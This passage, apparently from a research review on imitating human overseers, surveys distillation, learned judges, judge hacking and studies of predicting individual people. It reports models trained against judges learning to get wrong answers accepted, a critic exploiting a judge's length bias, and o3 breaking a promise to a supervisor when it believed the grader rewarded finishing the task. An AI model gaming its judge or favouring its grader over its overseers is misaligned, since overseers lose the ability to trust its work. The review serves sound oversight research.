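Subliminal learning can pass on traits that developers don't want, but developers also need imitation to pass on the overseer's caution. The evidence that it does is mixed. Gudibande and colleagues found that their student models became less toxic as they trained on more of ChatGPT's conversations, because they learned to decline some requests as ChatGPT does. This was one of the few things the students reliably learned by imitation, perhaps because declining a request takes so little ability.

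*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) distilled students that had already learned to refuse harmful requests, using only harmless tasks. In several model families, this weakened the refusals. The study also varied whether the training examples included the *chat template*, the standard markers that separate the user's words from the model's. This choice affected safety more than usefulness, so a developer who measured only the student's usefulness could miss most of the damage.

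These results are compatible because ChatGPT's conversations with the public gave students examples of declining, while the harmless tasks gave them no reason to decline. An overseer's recordings are likely to resemble the harmless tasks, since a good personal assistant may go years without getting a request she has to refuse. Developers would have to stage such requests for her caution to appear in the data.

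A stronger teacher can also be the worse choice for preserving behaviour a student already has. When Thinking Machines Lab trained an assistant on company documents, it became worse at following instructions. The lab tried to limit the loss by mixing ordinary conversations into the training data, and found that conversations written by the assistant's original version preserved its behaviour better than ones written by a larger model.

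### What a human teacher can't supply

A teacher model gives a probability for every possible next token, while a person gives only one answer. Suppose an overseer checks with the client on 10% of requests of a certain kind. Developers could read that figure from a teacher model's probabilities on a single request, but they would need a person's answers to nearly 900 similar requests to estimate it to within two percentage points. Busbridge and colleagues studied only teachers that supply full probabilities, and say they can't be sure their formula holds for students that learn from samples.

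On-policy distillation from a human is even less feasible. A person who spent five minutes grading each of 77,000 attempts would need more than three working years, and she still couldn't assign a probability to every word. Developers would have to train a model of her to do the grading, and the student would learn that model's mistakes too.

A teacher model can also write down its reasoning for the student to copy. A record of a human overseer's work contains the calendar she looked at and the email she sent, but very little of what she thought in between. Such a record is more like the conversations in Gudibande and colleagues' experiment, from which student models learned mostly style, than the worked solutions from which later ones learned mathematics. The overseer could talk through her reasons as she works, but people often can't explain how they make practised judgements.

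The gap between a person and a model is also hard to measure. The scaling law ranks teachers by how well they predict web pages, which does not measure how well someone runs a client's affairs. A model might already know more than its overseer about train timetables and much less about when a client is upset. The capacity gap could then be wide for one part of the job and absent for another, so a single figure for the assistant's fidelity would not show which part it copies worst.

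## Tests of learned judges against human raters

The most common distilled overseer today is the *learned judge*, a model that scores outputs in place of a human rater. Its job is easier than a full assistant's because it has to recognise a good email but not write one. It is also easier to test, since researchers can show the same outputs to the judge and to several people and compare their verdicts.

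### Two kinds of learned judge

A *reward model* learns from people's comparisons. The overseer sees two replies to the same request and picks the better one. The developers then train a network to give each reply y to a request x a score r(x, y). They usually assume that her chance of preferring reply a to reply b depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp[r(x, b) − r(x, a)])

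Training adjusts the network to reduce −log P(chosen reply preferred to rejected reply), averaged over all the overseer's comparisons. If 80% of the time she prefers an email that checks with the client to one that books immediately, the two emails' fitted scores should differ by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4.

The difference between the reward model's scores for two replies reflects how consistently a rater prefers one to the other, which may have little to do with how much is at stake. If she picks a correctly spelled email over a misspelled one 99% of the time, and an email that keeps a secret over one that leaks it just as often, both differences are log 99, or about 4.6. The reward model then penalizes a spelling mistake as much as a leak.

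The other kind of learned judge is an ordinary language model that developers prompt with written principles. In the best-known early example, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), a model criticised and rewrote its own answers according to a list of principles. A model then compared pairs of answers by similar principles, and its choices replaced human comparisons in training a reward model for harmlessness. Developers now often skip the reward model and use the prompted judge's verdicts directly as the reward. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think this could become the main way to train models on tasks that have no answer key (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026).

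A prompted judge needs no recorded comparisons, but it has only the principles the overseer could write down, and it applies its own interpretation of them. If she can tell that a client is upset but can't explain how, her instructions won't include that skill.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of a judge is raw agreement, the share of cases in which it gives the same verdict as a person. It can be very misleading when one verdict is rare. Suppose the overseer objects to 5 of every 100 emails. A judge that approves everything agrees with her 95% of the time. A second judge that objects to 5 emails, including 3 that she objects to, agrees with her 96% of the time.

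*Cohen's kappa* separates the two judges by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would match if each gave verdicts at random in their usual proportions. For the first judge it is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95, so κ is 0. For the second it is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so κ is (0.96 − 0.905)/0.095, or about 0.58.

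Human raters also disagree with one another, which limits how closely any judge can match them. In MT-Bench, experts compare pairs of conversations with language models and choose among three verdicts. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) reports that these experts agreed with each other 66% of the time, so a perfect copy of one expert would agree with another only about that often. Chance agreement was about one third, so κ, which corrects for chance, was (0.66 − 0.33)/0.67, or 0.49.

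### When a judge can replace a rater

Calderon and colleagues turned this comparison into a statistical test. They leave out one rater at a time and check whether the model or the person they left out agrees better with the remaining raters. Let ρ_f be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as that person, and ρ_h the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both. The model beats that rater if ρ_f is significantly greater than

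ρ_h − ε

where ε is an allowance for the model being cheaper. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 when the raters are crowd workers and 0.2 when they are experts. The model passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

For example, suppose the judge and one rater do equally well on 70 of 100 emails, the judge does better on 12, and the rater does better on 18. Then ρ_f is 0.82 and ρ_h is 0.88. If ε is 0.2, ρ_f needs to be clearly above 0.68, and it is. If ε is 0.1, ρ_f needs to be clearly above 0.78, and 100 emails are too few to show that it is.

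The results show why raw scores mean little on their own. In one task, crowd workers chose which of 16 relationships linked two words, and they agreed with one another only a third of the time. GPT-4o matched the majority's choice on just 38% of items in that task but still passed the test. On MT-Bench, it matched the majority on 68% of items but did not outperform any of the experts.

A judge can also pass without copying any particular rater. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge for a task of this kind always gives the majority's answer. If four raters out of five let an odd request through and the fifth always checks it with the client, a judge that never checks can get a perfect score. This is acceptable for labelling data, but not when the goal is to imitate one trusted overseer.

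In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) removed the requirement that the same people rate every item, and tested newer models. They drew three human verdicts on each item, replaced one at random with the model's, and measured agreement with and without the replacement. The model passes if they can be confident that the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10%. For example, if agreement among people is 0.60, agreement with the model included must stay above 0.56.

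The study tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models passed in 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset. With the best prompt for each pairing, they passed in 95. More capable models usually did better. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets. Of two open models from the same family, the one with 4 billion parameters passed on 2 of 17 datasets and the one with 12 billion passed on 8.

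More capable models didn't do better on every dataset, though. No model passed on a dataset about persuasiveness. Replacing one of the three human raters with Gemini 3.1 Pro cut agreement from 0.31 to 0.06, whereas the 4-billion-parameter model cut it only to 0.18.

The test seems to measure the right thing when people broadly agree. On one image dataset with known answers, people were right about 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. When people hardly agree, however, even random answers can pass, because there is little agreement for them to reduce. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only where agreement among people is at least 0.2. Several of their datasets of people's preferences between AI outputs fall below that.

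### Outputs optimised to score well

The outputs in these tests were not written to score well with the judge. In training, a model tries many outputs and learns to produce more of those that score well. The more bad answers it tries, the more likely the judge is to wrongly accept at least one, as with an assistant that searches through harmful plans, and training then makes that kind of mistake more common. Agreement on ordinary outputs is an average over what the model wrote before this training, so it is weak evidence of how well the judge will do on what the model learns to write.

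A small programming experiment shows the effect without any training. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a model with 1.7 billion parameters write 16 programs for each of 120 problems and judge its own programs. For a single program, the judge's pass rate was 20 percentage points higher than the true rate. When the judge selected the program it rated highest of the 16, the gap grew to 59 points. The selected programs passed their tests only slightly more often than the rest, 29% of the time compared with 27%.

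Gao, Schulman and Hilton had described this pattern for reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller ones on its verdicts. When they selected outputs by a smaller model's score, the large model's score rose at first and then fell. For picking the best of many samples, the gain in the large model's score followed

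d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gain is greatest when d is α/2β, and beyond that point more optimisation makes the outputs worse. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, notes that larger reward models suffered less from this, while a policy (the model in training) with 6 billion parameters over-optimised about as much as one with 1.2 billion.

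Zhou also trained models against judges. A 4-billion-parameter model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without an answer key, and learned to prefer the ones it had accepted. Its pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while its true accuracy went from 21% to 20%. Zhou then showed the answers to other judges not used in the training. The table gives the share of wrong answers each accepted.

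| Judge | Answers from before training | Answers from after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

The judges miss some of the same mistakes, so adding more judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent, as with the voting assistants in Christiano's reliability scheme. The wrong answers became shorter and neater, and the judges mostly rated them on how plausible they looked. When Zhou trained a model to satisfy all three judges at once, it learned to do so as well, and a fourth judge not used in the training accepted even more of its mistakes.

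These figures come from an extreme case. Zhou had the model answer without working through the problems, which kept its accuracy low. Write a for the model's accuracy, F for the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and M for the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge's pass rate then exceeds the true accuracy by

(1 − a)F − aM

which can never be more than 1 − a. When the models could reason at length and were right 76% to 88% of the time, the gap after training was only 9 to 13 percentage points. A learned judge is therefore most exposed when the model it trains is often wrong, as early assistants would be. Even then the outcome varies, and two of Zhou's five runs with a Gemma model showed no inflation at all.

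### Judge ability and the capability gap

Christiano's plan requires the overseer to stay ahead of the model she trains, so it matters whether a judge's reliability depends on its own ability or on how far it is behind that model. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models the success of oversight as a function of the difference between the overseer's and the model's Elo ratings on the task.

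Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that and soon overtook it. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts became less and less related to the truth. A weaker judge failed sooner. In real use, developers would have no answer key, so they wouldn't know when accuracy had peaked and they should stop training.

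Training two copies of the policy to argue against each other helped. One copy wrote a solution, the other (the critic) argued that it was wrong, and the judge read both. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near there, compared with 77.3% for a policy trained on the true answers. But the critic needed a word limit. Without one, the critic soon won almost every time by writing at length, because the judge was biased towards longer arguments.

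These results don't settle the question, because replacing a judge with a weaker one both lowers its ability and changes the gap between judge and policy. Wang tried to separate the two effects by training policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, against judges of several sizes. In one comparison, a 3-billion-parameter judge had a bigger lead over the 0.5-billion policy than a 7-billion-parameter judge had over the 1.5-billion one. If the gap determined how quickly a judge failed, the 3-billion judge should have lasted at least as long. Instead, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose halfway from its starting value to 100% in about 26 training steps, compared with about 90 for the 7-billion judge.

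How much the judges were eventually fooled varied mostly by judge. The table shows results for the smaller policy, with each judge's threshold set to accept 80% of correct answers at the start.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Accepted after 100–150 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45% | 91% |
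| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 43% | 99% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 27% | 89% |

Within each family, the larger judge did better, but judges of about the same size from different families differed widely. Even the best judge came to accept wrong answers that were easy to check. In one such answer, every step was correct except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. None of the 12 pairings of policy and judge raised accuracy on new problems by more than four percentage points. Rewarding the larger policy for correct answers raised its accuracy by 5.4 points, but the smaller policy gained little from either kind of reward.

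Wang's experiment covers a different range from Kenton and colleagues'. Nearly all of Wang's judges were at least as large as the policies, and they answered yes or no without reasoning first. The one smaller judge could solve about as many problems as the policy it judged, so there was hardly any gap to test. With only 12 pairings, Wang couldn't formally separate the two explanations either. Both studies support using the most capable judge available, but neither shows whether a fixed judge fails faster as the model it trains gets further ahead.

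A judge may also fail to recognise work that is better than its own. In *Evaluating Agentic Learning Harness Capabilities Without Labels via the Scaling Hypothesis*, Luthra, Jain and colleagues (2026) asked small models to choose between their own label for an email (phishing, spam or harmless) and that of a larger, more accurate model. They asked each question twice, reversing the order of the options. When a small model gave the same verdict both times, it chose its own label 78% of the time. When at least one label was right, it picked a right one only 25% of the time.

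The evidence is thin, since the models were small and old and were tested on only one set of emails. Some of the researchers work for a security company that sells an email-checking agent. But the result isn't surprising. After a model has labelled an email as spam, asking it which of two labels is right is much the same as asking it to label the email again.

Zhou found almost the opposite, that judges improve a great deal when they rely more on their own answers. Telling a judge to redo the calculation before giving a verdict hardly helped, and it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer first, it accepted only 1.2%. The judge could solve about 93% of the problems alone, but seeing someone else's answer had misled it.

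The two results are consistent if we account for the judge's ability relative to the policy. Zhou's judge worked through the problems and was far more accurate than the policy, which had to answer without working, while Luthra and colleagues' judge was the weaker model. A judge that relies on its own answer is better at rejecting mistakes if it is more accurate than the policy, but otherwise it tends to reject improvements. In Zhou's programming experiment, the effect also depended on the judge's ability. Writing its own solution first reduced the gap between an 8-billion-parameter judge's verdicts and the truth from 38 to 23 percentage points, but increased it from 59 to 64 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. Relying on its own answers would likewise mislead a judge much weaker than the model it oversees.

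### How shown reasoning affects a judge

In Christiano's scheme the overseer asks her assistants how they reached their answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a confident account of careful checking makes a judge more trusting, using five language models and 19 restaurant recommendations. Each recommendation either met all of a user's requirements or broke exactly one, and customer reviews that revealed the problem were always on display. The researchers varied whether each review named the restaurant it described. They also varied the account that came with the recommendation, from none to a detailed one that claimed to have double-checked everything.

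The judges caught 99.3% of the bad recommendations when there was no account and 100% with the most detailed one, but they also rejected more of the good ones. When the reviews didn't name the restaurant they described, the share of good recommendations the judges rejected rose from 39% to 60%.

In *signal detection theory*, a judge's *sensitivity* is how well it can tell good work from bad, and its *criterion* is how much doubt it needs before it rejects something. As the accounts became more detailed, sensitivity hardly changed, but the criterion moved towards rejection. A developer who measured only accuracy would have seen it fall from 80% to 70% and might have concluded that the judge had become less able. A judge that is too strict can be fixed by adjusting its criterion, but one that can't tell good work from bad needs replacing.

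Naming the restaurant in each review cut false rejections sharply, but they still rose as the account became more detailed. One Qwen model went from rejecting 25% of good recommendations to 65%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 changed little. The Qwen model's confidence was also not a useful sign of its mistakes, averaging 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a good recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one.

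Chen and colleagues' judges were too strict and Zhou's were too lenient, but they faced different tasks. Chen and colleagues wrote the accounts from fixed templates and didn't optimise them to fool the judges. Their judges could also see the evidence against each bad recommendation, while Zhou's had to work out whether an answer was right. Chen and colleagues' experiment therefore doesn't show that a judge would resist a misleading account that a model had learned to write, or one that hid an error the judge couldn't check.

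### Models that side with their grader

A model trained against a judge could get better scores by producing worse work. The training may also change what the model is trying to do. An assistant that tries to please the judge and one that tries to help the overseer behave identically as long as the judge rewards what the overseer wants. In July 2026, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published a way to tell the two apart.

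Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, make two copies of a model and train each on a separate set of thousands of invented documents. In one set, the automatic grader used in training rewards one kind of behaviour and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite. The other set swaps the two preferences. The documents describe only what each party prefers and never what AI models do, so the model has no behaviour to imitate. Any difference in how the two copies then behave shows which party the model follows.

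The researchers applied this to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, then finds that it can't finish the job without the tool.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
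| Late | 87% | 9% |

Højmark and colleagues report most of their results as a difference in *log-odds*, where a rate R becomes log[R/(1 − R)], so that changes are still visible when rates are near 0% or 100%. The difference grows from about 0.7 early in training to about 4.2 late. In each condition, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late model mostly did what the grader rewarded, so it mostly broke its promise when it believed the leadership wanted honesty, and mostly kept it when it believed the leadership wanted the task finished.

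The same trend appeared with harmless preferences, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding evaluations, models from later stages of training favoured the grader's preferences more when these conflicted with those of users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the conflict was between two of the others, the models' behaviour changed much less during training. This suggests that the later models were more responsive to the grader in particular, rather than better at absorbing whatever the documents said.

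Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on three models they had trained to please a known party. It identified the right party in most tests but was less reliable for the model trained to please users. The rise during o3's training was clear in some evaluations and uncertain in others. That run included no safety training, so the figures don't describe a finished product. The grader in the documents was an automatic code checker, not a model of a trusted person.

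Training a model to cheat on tests made it side with the grader more, even on coding style. The average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

Approval-based training takes most of its ratings from a learned judge. A judge that matched the overseer's ratings more closely would give the assistant fewer chances to gain by satisfying the judge instead of the overseer. But good behaviour under such a judge doesn't show which of them the assistant is trying to satisfy. The late o3 model, for example, usually kept its promise when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Developers would have to test what an assistant does when it believes that the judge and the overseer would rate its behaviour differently.

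## Measurements of how well models predict particular people

An assistant trained to imitate an overseer has to copy her actions, whereas a model trained only to judge has to copy just her verdicts. The closest measurements of how well models copy a person's actions come from chess players, survey respondents and volunteers in psychology experiments, because researchers can compare each person's recorded choices with a model's predictions. None of these people was supervising an AI, but the studies test whether a more capable model copies a person more accurately.

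### Chess players

Programs have played chess better than any human since about 2005, and people of every level have played more than a billion recorded games online. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) used games from the website Lichess, sorted by the players' ratings, from 1100 to 1900. It measured several programs' *move-matching accuracy*, the share of positions in which a program chose the move the person had played.

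Stockfish, then the reigning computer chess champion, matched 33–41% of the human players' moves. Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, matched up to 46%. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg then trained a network like Leela's on human games instead of games against itself. They made nine versions of this network, called Maia, one for each band of ratings. The best version matched 52.9% of moves, and each version was most accurate for players rated close to those it had learned from.

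Limiting how far ahead the chess engine Stockfish could search made it easier to beat, but the strongest version still best predicted the moves of players at almost every level, including weak ones. Some playing ability helps with prediction, presumably because all players are trying to find good moves. Training on human moves helped much more. Adding search to Maia, a model trained this way, cut its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, even though engines need search to play well.

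These results support Yudkowsky's claim that imitating a Go master is harder than beating him. Each version of Maia learned from 12 million games but still failed to predict nearly half the moves. Leela can go from random moves to superhuman strength with that many games of self-play. Some of Maia's misses were unavoidable, because two players with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position, and a program that predicts a single move can't match both.

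Progress since then has been slow. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine versions with a single network, and *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) introduced a larger program called Allie. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compared these models with its own, Maia-3, on 884,049 positions.

| Program | Parameters | Moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the version nearest the player's rating | 92 million | 51.6% |
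| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Allie, without search | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Allie, with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, small | 5 million | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, medium | 23 million | 56.6% |
| Maia-3, large | 79 million | 57.1% |

Making Maia-3 sixteen times larger improved its predictions by 1.7 points. The smallest version still beat GPT-3.5, a general language model 35,000 times its size. Monroe and colleagues also used their network design in the chess engine Leela, which gained more than 100 Elo points and won tournaments against Stockfish. The same design therefore helped with both imitating people and winning games, and the training data determined which of the two a network learned.

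A strong chess network can also be made to play weakly. *Playing Dumb* (2026) explains that Maia-2 takes the players' ratings as an input and processes the same position differently depending on those ratings. An assistant more capable than its overseer could in principle imitate her in the same way, if its training data included people at her level.

Copying one particular player takes more data. According to *Matilda* (2026), further training on a player's own games raises accuracy by 4 to 5 points but requires at least 5,000 games. With about 1,000 games, the general model often predicts the player better. A newer method, Maia4All, starts from a set of typical players and needs only about 20 games. Developers could likewise start an assistant from a model of people who do the overseer's job. The assistant may then learn a style she shares with her colleagues more easily than a scruple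 that only she has.

### People interviewed for two hours

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances, filled in a personality questionnaire and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated these tasks. A language model predicted each participant's answers from their interview.

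The participants repeated their own survey answers only 79.5% of the time, so even a very good copy might agree with them no more often than that. Researchers therefore often divide a model's accuracy by the participants' own consistency. The first version of the study, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, became known for a score of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this score is relative to the participants' consistency, so the model agreed with them less than 85% of the time.

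A revision in November 2026 used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The last column below shows each method's score on a scale from 0% (giving everyone the most common answer) to 100% (matching the participants' own consistency).

| Source of the prediction | Accuracy | Accuracy divided by consistency | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
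| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Dividing by consistency gives every method a high score. Even a program with no information about the individual scores 75%, and adding the interview raises this to 87%. The last column is a better measure of how much the model learned about each person, and the results there are still impressive.

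More information about the participants didn't improve predictions of their choices in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 when the model had only demographic facts and 0.29 when it had the interview and survey answers. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and when participants repeated the games, their choices differed from their original ones by 0.21. Park and colleagues link the failure to *hyper-rationality*, models' tendency to choose the option that earns the most money more often than people do. They suggest that interviews may show what people value but not how they act when they have something to gain or lose. If an overseer's description of her principles were used as training data, it might have the same weakness.

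The revision also compared the two models on the same people. Opus 5.5 was about 4 points more accurate than GPT-4o on the survey but had no clear advantage on the games. GPT-4o's answers also varied more from one run to the next. A standard correction estimates what a correlation r between model and person would be without such variation:

corrected r = r / √(a · b)

Here, a is the correlation between a person's answers on two occasions, and b is the same correlation for the model. After this correction, the two models were indistinguishable on the survey. The newer model's advantage may therefore have come mostly from giving more consistent answers.

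On some measures, Opus 5.5 imitated the participants less accurately than GPT-4o. When both models had only the interviews, the spread of Opus 5.5's survey answers was 84% of the participants', compared with 93% for GPT-4o. Opus 5.5 also exaggerated the effects of five psychology experiments by a median factor of 5.2, compared with 3.3 for GPT-4o. Training on other participants' answers to the same questions improved accuracy more than using a stronger model did. It raised the accuracy of a 27-billion-parameter open model from 69.0% to 75.2%, higher than that of Opus 5.5.

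### Why digital twins did worse

A *digital twin* here is a language model that is given a particular person's past answers and asked to respond as that person would. For *Twin-2K-500* (2025), Olivier Toubia and colleagues collected answers to more than 500 questions from over 2,000 Americans. On questions withheld from them, the twins matched participants' answers 87% as often as participants matched their own when asked again, which is close to Park and colleagues' result.

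Peng, Gui, Toubia and colleagues (2025) then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, reported in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. Their accuracy measure gives partial credit, so a twin that answers 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 when the person answered 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
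| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Predictions based on the long record were barely more accurate than predictions based on 14 demographic facts. On average, the twins' answers were closer to those the model gave with no personal information than to those of the people they represented. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than the older GPT-4.1.

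The two sets of results are compatible. Toubia and colleagues' first study did not compare twins with models that had only demographic facts, so much of the 87% could reflect what is true of nearly everyone. Also, Park and colleagues originally correlated each person's answers with the model's across many questions, while Peng and colleagues correlated answers across people, one question at a time.

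Suppose one client rates three statements 7, 4 and 2, another rates them 5, 4 and 1, and the model predicts 6, 4 and 2 for both. Its predictions correlate above 0.95 with each client's ratings across the three statements. But because they are the same for both clients, they give no information about how the clients differ.

The studies also asked different kinds of questions. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview, but the transcripts still contained explicit answers to about 10% of the questions and enough evidence to infer answers to about another 40%. Peng and colleagues asked about new topics, such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation, on which a person's earlier answers may have little bearing.

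In their revision, Park and colleagues repeated one of Peng and colleagues' tests. When the model had both interviews and survey answers, it agreed with the person 73% of the time and with a model given no personal information 64% of the time. When it had only demographic facts, it agreed with the person 61% of the time and with the uninformed model 75% of the time. So models can capture what is individual about someone when they have enough relevant information. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested predictions of personality and found that models captured this in only a few combinations of model and trait. It warns that a low average error isn't evidence that a model has copied the individual.

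### Predicting one choice or making a whole series

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025) describes Centaur, a model that Marcel Binz and colleagues trained to predict human choices. They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports that Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks.

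*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when Centaur makes every choice itself. In one task, a player chooses repeatedly between two options. The first pays out 80% of the time and the second 20%, and after 50 rounds the odds swap without warning. People notice after several rounds and change their choice. Centaur predicted the next choice well when it was given a history of choices made by a standard model of learning. When it was given only its own earlier choices, it switched weakly, and in some runs it never switched at all. The original Llama model was worse at predicting choices, but its switching was more like people's.

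A much simpler program, which always predicts that players will repeat their last choice, shows how this can happen. It is right most of the time, because players change their minds only occasionally, but when it plays by itself it never changes its choice. An assistant could score well in the same way by continuing whatever the overseer was already doing, and then fail to stop when a plan went wrong. Ross and Bagnell's theorems describe this gap between the recorded situations and the situations the copy meets when it acts, and developers can find it only by letting the assistant act.

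Centaur has passed at least one test of this kind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which criticises the larger claims made for Centaur, notes that its developers gave the model its own earlier choices as input in another task. It reproduced the mixture of strategies that people use, including the less effective one. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that even if Centaur predicted behaviour perfectly, it would not be a model of cognition, because it includes no proposed mechanism for how people think. For an assistant, this matters mainly in situations unlike those in its training data, where past correct predictions are weak evidence that the next one will be correct.

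### What size and further training change

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested 45 language models on 20 sets of questions about opinions, moral dilemmas, risky choices and other matters. The models had to predict how a group of people would divide among the possible answers. In its basic form, the score is

S = 100 · (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U))

where P is how people answered, Q is the model's prediction, U gives every option an equal share, and TVD is total variation distance, the measure used earlier for the block-stacking robot. If people divide 90–10 between two options, equal shares are 0.4 away from the truth. A prediction of 70–30 is 0.2 away, so it scores 50.

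The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Ten models scored below zero, which means they did worse than a prediction of equal shares. Within each model family, scores rose roughly with the logarithm of model size. Allowing Claude to reason before answering lowered its score slightly, to 39.5. Scores also fell when the models predicted a narrower group, especially one defined by religious practice.

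Hu and colleagues also compared base models, which have learned only to predict text, with versions further trained to follow instructions and give answers people like. The further training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where most people agreed, but lowered them where opinion was widely divided. On questions with two options, it lowered scores when the split was more even than roughly 76–24. Hu and colleagues explain that predicting text minimises forward KL divergence, while the further training minimises reverse KL divergence, which favours a single good answer. On the same questions, Centaur preserved the range of answers better but scored 8.5, compared with 16.6 for the ordinary instruction-trained version of the same Llama model.

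In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) tested 85 models of the same design, trained on the same web text with different amounts of computation, and then 35 larger models. More computation improved predictions of opinions, experimental choices and people's later lives. But the researchers don't expect scale alone to improve predictions on at least a third of the experimental tasks. The difficult tasks included some where attitudes to risk varied between people, and some where people and models generalised differently. When the researchers fine-tuned models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on human choices, the larger models did no better on four of the five most difficult tasks.

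The study of later lives is relevant to whether an assistant could learn how its overseer changes. Models predicted people's 2019 answers from their earlier ones, which went back as far as 1986, and the best model was right 65% of the time. Ziems and colleagues estimated that raising accuracy by another 5 percentage points would take over 1,000 times as much computation, and that accuracy would level off at about 77%.

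Some abilities make a model worse at imitating people. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) found that models remembered nearly everything in tasks where people forget, even when told to act like someone with a limited memory. It found no evidence that GPT-5.4 did better than less advanced models. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) tested twelve models on simulating how people protect their data. Smaller models often did better than larger ones, though the differences between models were small overall.

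An assistant that doesn't forget can misjudge what a person will notice or understand, though its overseer would probably welcome its memory in other tasks. In the memory study, ordinary models playing students predicted that the students would answer every question correctly, so they were poor at predicting which documents would help real learners. An assistant with this fault might mention a warning only on page six of a report and expect its overseer to remember it.

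### From short answers to a day of judgement

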